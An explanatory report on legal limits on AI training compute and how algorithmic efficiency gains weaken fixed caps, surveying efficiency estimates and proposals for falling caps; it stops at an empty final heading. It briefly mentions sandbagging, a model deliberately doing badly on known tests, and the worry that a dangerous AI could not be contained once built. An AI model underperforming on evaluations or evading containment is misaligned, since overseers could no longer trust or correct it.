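# Adjusting Limits on Training Compute for Algorithmic Progress

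## What a limit on training compute is

A limit on training compute is a legal threshold for the amount of computation a developer uses to train an AI model. A developer that exceeds it may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, or stop training. The European Union's AI Act and laws in California and New York include such limits, and some proposed treaties would forbid training runs above a set size.

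Lawmakers chose to limit computation because, other things being equal, models trained with more of it are more capable. But researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less computation, so a fixed limit allows more capable models each year. Policy researchers discuss three main remedies: lowering the limit on a set schedule, having an agency reset it, and measuring computation in a unit that accounts for efficiency gains. Another proposal would keep the limit fixed and restrict research on algorithms instead.

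### Counting the operations

To train a model, a developer feeds it data, mostly text, and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Each adjustment takes arithmetic on decimal numbers. One such operation is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, the chip's speed is the car's speed.

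The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the standard formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the share of that peak that the chips reach on average. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, which rounds to 10^15. So 1,000 H100s running for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) at half their peak speed perform 1,000 × 2.6 million × 10^15 × 0.5 FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10^24.

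A developer can also estimate training compute from the model's design. For a typical large language model, it is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

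The two methods agree fairly well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, reports that the two estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 pairs. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent. Neither figure matters much when the limits under discussion differ by a factor of ten.

Deciding what to count is harder. The Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. But the Commission excludes exploratory research that yields more efficient training techniques, and the training of a parent model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate (distillation). A developer can therefore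 use a lot of compute to find a better algorithm or train a large parent model, and report only a small amount for the model that benefits.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of general data. They point out that scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute, and that others fine-tune the same model many times, so each version would need a new count. Post-training has grown since they wrote. Erben and colleagues put its share at about 20 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Including that share still changes the total little, and the total is a poor measure of how much post-training improves a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase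 in training compute would.

### From compute to ability

The amount of compute used in training helps predict a model's performance. By training many models of different sizes, researchers found that validation loss, a model's average prediction error on text it was not trained on, falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. Such regularities are called scaling laws, and companies use them to forecast how a large model will perform before they pay to train it. Erben and colleagues show the same pattern across 231 language models from many developers. The pattern is most consistent among models with the same architecture and training algorithm. A better algorithm shifts the whole curve, so the same compute gives a lower loss.

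Lawmakers care about what a model can do, which loss predicts only loosely. Smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. They may well be right, but a rule aimed at dangerous capabilities has to deal with tasks where only a working answer counts.

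Erben and colleagues find that training compute weakly predicts a model's average performance across many tasks and poorly predicts its performance on any single task. In one experiment they cite, specialised fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of the model's original training compute. They still think such techniques need a large amount of pre-training to build on, and small models tuned this way seem less flexible than larger ones. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, and each correlation is imperfect.

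### Caps and triggers

A compute trigger is a level of training compute above which duties apply, though training stays legal. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of July 2026), the law presumes that a model above that level has "high impact capabilities", defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may also contest the presumption. A lower level, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose", which brings lighter duties such as documentation.

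In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, but two state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, use the same threshold to define which models they cover.

A compute cap is an amount of computation that no training run may exceed. The best-known detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence until developers can do it safely. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains MIRI's numbers. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Training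 runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and would be monitored. Existing models would stay in use, including those trained with far more compute than the cap.

| Level (FLOP) | Where | What happens above it | Time on 1,000 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's proposed agreement | Approval and monitoring | 3 hours |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Model likely counts as general-purpose | 28 hours |
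| 10^24 | MIRI's proposed agreement | Prohibition | 12 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of high impact capabilities | 116 days |
| 10^26 | California and New York laws | Duties on developers | 3.2 years |

A trigger is meant to select models for scrutiny, while a cap is meant to keep an ability from being built. Compute is a crude measure, and its errors can do more harm under a cap. If a trigger catches a harmless model, later tests will show that it is harmless, and the regulator can relax the developer's duties. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute limits as an "initial filter" of this sort, and they oppose letting compute alone determine which safety measures a developer must take. Under a cap, compute alone determines whether a model may be trained, and no later test can correct a mistake.

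MIRI's staff accept that a compute limit is crude because they doubt that a test after training would come in time, since a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain once it exists. The disagreement is over whether a developer can safely hold a finished model long enough to examine it, and someone who thinks so has little need for a cap.

The two aims also require changing the number in different ways. Erben and colleagues think the EU trigger should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they advise raising it to 10^26 because developers keep building larger ones. A cap tied to a fixed level of danger should not rise just because the largest training runs grow. It should fall as algorithms improve, and only a better understanding of the risks, or a society better prepared for them, would justify raising it.

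### Why the limits use compute

The first advantage is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to plan and budget for a run that occupies thousands of chips for months. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be reasonably sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before pre-training begins. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the AI Act's recitals contain a similar assumption, that providers will know before a model is complete that they will pass 10^25 FLOP. Nobody can measure a model's abilities at that stage, and forecasts of particular abilities remain unreliable.

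Compute is also easier for an outsider to check than a model's abilities. Cloud companies already know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and an inspector can verify usage without seeing the model's design or training data. Testing for an ability requires access to the model and considerable skill. A model that fails the test may still have the ability, since a better prompt or some fine-tuning might have drawn it out. A developer can also make a model do badly on a known test, a practice called sandbagging. Cutting compute to get around a limit is less useful to a developer, because with the same algorithm it makes the model worse.

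Training runs that use more compute also cost more. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 figures, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip time and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

Outside checks, however, work best on large, declared sites. Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators could find every undeclared run without new legal powers or international agreements. MIRI's staff acknowledge that clusters as small as 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably, but note that 16 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models get better results by computing for longer when they answer, which weakens the link between training compute and the results users get.

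### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Training gets cheaper through better hardware and through better algorithms, and the effects on a compute limit are quite different.

Hardware price-performance is the number of operations a dollar buys. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. MIRI's staff put the cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run at around a million dollars. If price-performance kept doubling at that rate, the same run would cost roughly $370,000 three years later. The resulting model would be no better, because it would be trained with the same method and the same number of operations. But more groups could afford the run, so a regulator would have more groups to watch.

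Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given performance. It improves when researchers find better architectures, training procedures or ways of using data, so that a training run of a given size achieves more. The AI Act lists both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to amend its compute threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect that the second reflects a misunderstanding, since cheaper hardware does not change what a given amount of compute can achieve.

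The efficiency factor, g, is the number by which the compute needed for a fixed performance is divided each year. If g is 3, the rate that MIRI's staff take from research published in 2024, the same performance needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times less compute after three years. A developer could then comply with a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP and still train a model that would take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods. That is nearly three times the EU's trigger and about five times the training compute that MIRI's staff give for gpt-oss-120B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025.

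To hold performance where it was, the cap would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s at full speed could perform in about ten hours. MIRI's staff set the initial cap low to allow for part of this progress, since they expect an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. After that, they rely mainly on controls on algorithm research to keep g low. The effect of algorithmic progress on a fixed cap depends heavily on g. Over the same three years, a run at the cap would come to match one using 8 times as much compute today if g were 2, and 125 times as much if g were 5.

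## How fast training gets more efficient

Researchers estimate the efficiency factor, g, by fixing a level of performance and comparing the training compute that developers needed to reach it in different years. If a given test score took 10^24 FLOP in 2023 and 10^23 FLOP in 2025, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, so g is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. In general, if the requirement falls from C1 to C2 over t years:

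g = (C1 / C2)^(1/t)

The data for this calculation are poor. Developers of leading models seldom publish their training compute, so researchers often rely on outside estimates. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, also stop being useful within a few years because new models score close to the maximum. Central estimates of g for language models run from about 2 to 60, and most have wide error margins.

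### Measurements up to 2023

In an early study of image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and compared the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, which is a g of about 1.7.

Their result depends on the chosen benchmark and score, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. If the target score is easy, early models can reach it with only a little more compute than later ones, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If the target is hard, an early model might need an enormous amount of compute, so algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress.

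For language models, the standard figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who studied hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become. The researchers then assumed that each year's better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more data. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens performs like an older one with N × e^(rt) parameters trained on D × e^(st) tokens, where t is the number of years since a reference year. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(r+s) each year. With the fitted values, it halves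 about every eight months, which gives a g of about 2.8, usually rounded to 3 by later writers. Over the whole period, efficiency improved about 22,000-fold.

This estimate covers pre-training only. It also assumes, falsely, that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly bias the result, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review whose author worked on the 2024 study, accepts that this criticism may be devastating. Using updated data, the review gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 for the study's g.

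### Newer estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with worn-out benchmarks by putting 38 of them on one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted this relationship:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and the slope is how sharply scores on a given benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Since many models have scores on several benchmarks, researchers can use the fitted scale to compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

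To separate better methods from extra compute, they used a second equation:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models in one family share their methods and differ mainly in size. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply F by e^(0.297/0.168), so g, the factor by which training gets more efficient each year, is about 6.

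Estimates of g range from 1 to 50, mainly because the estimate of k comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family gives a g of about 4, and Llama 3.1 gives about 20. The researchers suspect that the Llama 3.1 figure is wrong but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods (the highest b) instead of the most capable models, g rose to about 9.

Aaron Scher of MIRI estimated g without fitting k. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he took models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of 13 score thresholds, he drew a line over time through the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The median of the slopes gives a g of 16. An average weighted towards thresholds with more data gives about 57, which he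 rounds to 60. His best guess is 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

The method is sensitive to a few models. The threshold at 45 points gives a g of almost 30,000, and the one at 50 gives about 2. The line at 45 begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with much less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Algorithms are very unlikely to have improved that much in a week. A reader on the forum where Scher published the analysis argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another very large model, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The reader then withdrew that claim but still preferred the median.

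By the end of the exchange, Scher and the reader disagreed less than the headline suggests. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a score of 65, and the reader predicted about 13-fold. The reader thought even a 13-fold fall would overstate true progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that 3-fold was too low for this kind of measurement.

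Scher also compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, g would be about 40. This comparison doesn't rely on a fitted line, but it covers only one pair of models, from a developer he chose for its efficiency.

A much larger study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, into the contributions of training compute, methods shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and factors particular to the model. Progress in shared methods alone cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a g of roughly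 3 to 3.5.

They then asked, as Scher had, how little training compute a model could use and still reach a fixed score, here a modest 15 per cent after correction for guessing. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, and with small developers included it fell about 8,000-fold. Over the study's 30-month window, these falls correspond to g values of about 5 and 36. The same data therefore give values from 3 to 36, depending on whether researchers average over the field or follow the most efficient models, and on which developers they include.

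Other estimates in 2026 draw on earlier work. Epoch AI puts g at about 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, for all training compute including post-training. It describes this as a guess that might change from day to day. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four published estimates and got about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He gave most weight to inference efficiency, which is how efficiently a finished model uses compute to answer, so his figure is weak evidence about training efficiency.

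| Source | Data | What it measures | g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 15 image models, 2012–2019 | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7 | none given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Hundreds of language models, 2012–2023 | Pre-training, fixed loss | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Mostly pre-training, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Models from 2023–2025 | Least compute for a fixed score | 16–60 | 2–200 |
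| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Progress shared by all developers | 3–3.5 | none given |
| Epoch AI | Review of earlier studies | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | Mainly inference | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

Policy documents use different figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3 to 60.

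### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap comes from measuring two kinds of progress under the same name. Frontier progress is the fall in compute needed to reach the best performance so far. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match performance that others have already reached. Scher explicitly measured catch-up progress, while Ho, Denain and colleagues tried in their main analysis to measure progress among the most capable models.

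Catch-up is likely to be faster because a developer that follows can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, may be able to copy published methods, and knows that the goal is achievable. Mertens and colleagues found a similar divide. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in their last period, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, the best in their first. That extra compute was enough to account for the whole improvement in score, and better methods played a modest part. Better methods were the main reason that small models reached scores others had reached long before. The figures for the largest commercial models come from outside estimates, but the same pattern appeared when those models were left out.

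Frontier progress is also harder to measure than catch-up progress, which requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress directly would require knowing how well a model trained with, for example, 2023 methods and 2025 amounts of compute would have performed, and usually nobody trained that model. Instead, researchers usually train small models with the old methods and extrapolate, or fit a statistical model, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did.

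The estimated gain also depends on the benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. Recent benchmarks favour recent models because developers did not train earlier models for them, and some models' training data may have included the test questions. Both effects make g look larger than it is for abilities in general.

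Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. When a small model is trained to imitate a large one, the large model's training compute usually goes uncounted. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff, Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a smaller copy of the language model BERT that kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Counting only the copy's compute gives an efficiency gain of about thirtyfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues left models made this way out of their main analysis. Scher included them because developers will use existing models to train new ones. He also notes that developers often do not disclose using this technique, so nobody can exclude all such models.

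Reasoning models distort the count in another way. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI believes that o1 was built from GPT-4o, and that the additional training used less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Training compute also leaves out the extra compute that o1 uses to answer. Epoch AI's 2026 review cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute on some benchmarks. Measured over two years, a single gain of that size would multiply the annual rate by the square root of 10, turning an underlying g of 3 into about 9.5. The rate would then fall back unless another such method followed.

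### Which kind of progress a cap has to offset

A compute cap works if no training run below it can produce a dangerous model, so the relevant g is the rate at which the compute needed to reach a dangerous ability falls. This is catch-up progress if an existing model already has the ability, and frontier progress if no model has it yet.

Both catching up with existing models and going beyond them matter for MIRI's proposed agreement. Existing models above its cap of 10^24 FLOP would stay in use, so a developer that obeyed the cap could study them and, unless the rules prevented it, train on their outputs. If the best existing model took 10^26 FLOP, developers working at the cap would need a 100-fold gain in efficiency to match it. That would take a little over four years if efficiency grows by a factor of 3 each year, about 18 months if the factor is 20, and less than 14 months if it is 60.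 But MIRI's main concern is superintelligence, which no existing model has reached, and imitation would not help developers much in going beyond the best existing model. Epoch AI notes that distillation makes a given level of ability easier to reach but does not produce abilities beyond those of existing models.

A cap therefore has to offset catch-up progress at least until runs at the cap match the best earlier models. After that, it has to offset frontier progress. A government that thinks today's best models are already too dangerous to spread has to use the catch-up rate from the start. A government that worries only about later models can count on some delay, but the delay could be short because estimates of catch-up progress are high.

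Catch-up might slow down once a cap is in force. The rates that Scher and others measured come from years in which developers kept releasing stronger models to imitate, and under a cap the supply of new ones would stop. Companies can also keep their best methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how smaller developers catch up with leading ones, notes that such secrecy could substantially slow smaller developers' progress. Mertens and colleagues found a large gap in efficiency between developers, estimating that Microsoft's models got about 60 times as much out of each unit of compute as those of small developers. The gains that developers have already published would still be available.

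Which g applies also depends on what compute the law counts. If a cap left out the parent model's compute, as the European Commission's guidelines do, it would have to offset the full thirtyfold saving in the DistilBERT example. The saving would be smaller if the law counted some of the parent's compute toward the smaller model's total. A cap on training compute also has to offset whatever developers gain by letting a model run longer when it answers. Epoch AI's researchers think that updating the thresholds from time to time would be enough if better pre-training algorithms were the only change, but is probably not enough now that developers also improve their models in these other ways.

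### Whether there is a single rate

All the estimates so far treat g as one number that applies at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In a series of ablations, they changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same validation loss. The components were the activation function, the positional encoding (how the model keeps track of word order), normalisation, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser.

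Most of these changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared a modern Transformer that combined all the improvements with an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced after 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements overlap. The researchers then multiplied 7.9 by published estimates for changes they had not tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result was about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

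They explain this by noting that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the Transformers' loss fell faster as compute rose. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a high loss, which small models can reach, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. This follows from the scaling laws. If the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−x) with an old method and C^(−y) with a new one, the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor proportional to C^(1 − x/y), where C is the compute the old method needs. This factor grows with C if y is larger than x, and is the same at every scale if they are equal, which is the assumption behind using a single g.

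The researchers extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of data by another 3.7, and the remaining improvements by about 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold over 11 years, or a g of 2.1. In training runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the decade may have been about 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips.

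The measured rate also depends on which older method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. Measured against LSTMs, the models' efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year, because their advantage over LSTMs increases with scale even if nobody invents anything new. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the same models' advantage stays at a factor of two, so their efficiency does not grow.

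This could be good news for a cap. If part of the historical g came from ever larger training runs, that part should stop when runs can no longer grow. Progress would also be slower under a low cap than under a high one. But the evidence for this is thin. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. The researchers did not test data quality, post-training or distillation.

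Those omissions matter because small models seem to gain a lot from these techniques. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At a g of 10, training efficiency would have improved a million-fold between them, yet their designs are fairly similar. The review finds better data, especially synthetic data written by stronger models, a plausible explanation for much of the gain. It also notes that models improved in the year before the review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains that appear only at larger scale. Mertens and colleagues likewise found their largest savings in small models.

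The two sets of findings are compatible. Better architectures may help large runs most, while better data and imitation may help small ones most. If so, g varies with the size of the run and the ability in question, and a value measured among the largest models may be wrong for runs near 10^24 FLOP. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they lacked the data to test this in detail. A schedule that lowers a cap at one fixed rate would include any resulting error.

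### Whether AI is speeding up the research

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, which could raise g. MIRI staff described anecdotal evidence that AI was beginning to speed up development significantly inside AI companies, and Tadepalli notes that the companies report such gains. However, each company publishes different statistics, so outsiders cannot easily compare them. For example, Anthropic's staff sorted their model research into 378 types of task and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only overall shares.

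Tadepalli's model shows how such gains could affect g. He compares efficiency growth with growth in the research workforce. Headcount at leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and efficiency by about 2.5. In his model, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Suppose AI assistance doubled the growth rate of research effort, so that effort rose by a factor of about 5.6 a year instead of 2.4. If the return on effort stayed the same, g would rise from 2.5 to about 6.3.

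Progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips only if that return stays above one, because each round of improvement has to add enough research capacity to achieve the next, harder one. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52, which he describes as "on the knife-edge". AI also has to take over new research tasks quickly enough, which he thinks is more likely. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he warns that this is not a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Uncertainty about the growth of efficiency contributed more to the spread of outcomes than all his other inputs combined.

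His calculation leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training new models. If the benefits of many improvements appear only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, then more research effort will not raise g much unless compute also grows. Epoch AI's reviewer cites this as a reason he now thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely, though he does not rule it out. He adds that better data may take less compute to develop, and that AI systems doing research might find efficient methods that people have missed.

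Nobody has yet measured the effect of AI assistance on g. The data in the studies above stop in 2025 or earlier, and none of the researchers separated the contribution of AI from that of a growing human workforce. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of the best models began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024. That was several months before the rise of reasoning models, and benchmark scores alone cannot show what caused the acceleration. In simulations, their method could detect a doubling in the rate of improvement within two to three months if the data were fairly clean, but on average it also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of the cases where there was none.

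## Caps that fall on a fixed schedule

Lawmakers could estimate the efficiency factor once, write it into the law, and let the cap fall by that factor every year without any further decision. The rule would be:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

If the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of g each year, and the cap falls at the same rate, the cap after t years is C0/g^t, where C0 is the cap on the day the law takes effect. A training run at the cap in the fifth year would then produce a model about as capable as a run at the cap on the first day.

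The table starts from 10^24 FLOP, the cap in MIRI's proposed agreement, and uses four rates from the range of published estimates.

| Yearly rate | After 1 year (FLOP) | After 3 years (FLOP) | After 5 years (FLOP) | Cap halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 12 months |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 4.6 months |
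| 16 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 9.5 × 10^17 | 3 months |

The caps for rates of 2 and 16 differ by a factor of 8 after one year and almost 33,000 after five.

In practice the cap would probably fall in steps. With yearly steps and a rate of 3, just before each reduction it would be too high by a factor of three. Quarterly steps would cut that to about 1.3. Lawmakers could also set each year's cap at the level the formula gives for the end of that year.

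A falling cap also needs a rule for which date's cap applies to a long training run. A group with 16 H100s needs about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the cap started there and fell by a factor of 3 a year, it would be nine times lower by the end of the run. The group could still lawfully finish if the cap on its starting date applied. This would do little harm if the group kept to its original methods, because its model would be no more capable than one trained with the same compute on the first day. But a developer can switch to better data or a better training method partway through. A stricter rule would stop any run once its total passed the cap in force at the time, which for this group would happen after about ten months.

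### Proposals to lower a cap over time

The best-known call for a falling cap comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in a 2023 article for *TIME*. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, which he thought was far too short. More than 60 years had passed since people first conceived of AI, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that long. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a ceiling on training compute. Governments would "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He wanted no exceptions, even for governments and militaries.

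His time frame is a problem for the formula. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell by a factor of 3 a year would be about 5 billion FLOP after 30 years, which an H100 performs in about five millionths of a second. Nobody could train a useful language model with so little compute, so efficiency cannot keep improving at that rate for 30 years. A schedule meant to last for decades would need a floor, and nobody knows how high it should be.

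In another open letter from 2023, the signatories called for an international AI treaty that would set global compute thresholds, "with a procedure to lower these over time to account for algorithmic improvements", and create a commission to monitor compliance. The clause doesn't specify whether crossing a threshold would be forbidden or would only bring extra duties.

The most detailed of the three is the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which Miotti wrote while working at the AI company Conjecture. Countries would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21. Miotti calls both numbers imperfect proxies for what a model can do. He expects dangerous AI to need less compute over time because of algorithmic progress and other improvements, such as new ways of prompting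 a finished model, so member countries would meet at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold.

None of the three proposals specifies a rate, so none is strictly a fixed schedule. The difference matters most when governments disagree. Miotti's draft requires members to hold a review but not to lower the cap, so if they cannot agree on a new one, the old cap stays and becomes looser every year as algorithms improve. Under a fixed schedule, the cap would keep falling during a deadlock, and countries that wanted it to stop would have to persuade the others.

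The starting level matters as well. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that they would start regulation at compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Proposed levels for an outright ban also vary. Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty would prohibit all development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times Miotti's cap. If Bilge's cap fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would take about three years to reach Miotti's starting level. Unlike an error in the rate, which grows every year, an error in the starting level stays the same size.

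Some advocates give a weaker reason for lowering a limit. The think tank CFG, in its AI safety recommendations for South Korea, wants a threshold for high-risk models "adjusted downwards periodically" as algorithms and hardware improve. Cheaper hardware does not change what a run with a given amount of compute achieves, so a schedule that also counted chip improvements would lower the cap too fast.

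Calls to slow AI development multiplied in 2026. In one of them, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose that AI companies use no more than 15 per cent of their compute for research and development that makes AI more capable. Companies would publish how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by a year. They expect a year to be too short and would use it to set up a more lasting regime, possibly MIRI's agreement.

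The proposed cap limits capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's compute and doesn't limit the size of any single training run. It could slow the growth of algorithmic efficiency, because experiments to improve algorithms count towards the 15 per cent. But the amount of compute in that share grows as the company buys chips. In the proposal's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research. If it cut that to 15 per cent and then increased its stock of chips to a little over four times the original, it would be using as much compute for capabilities research as before.

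### What a wrong rate costs

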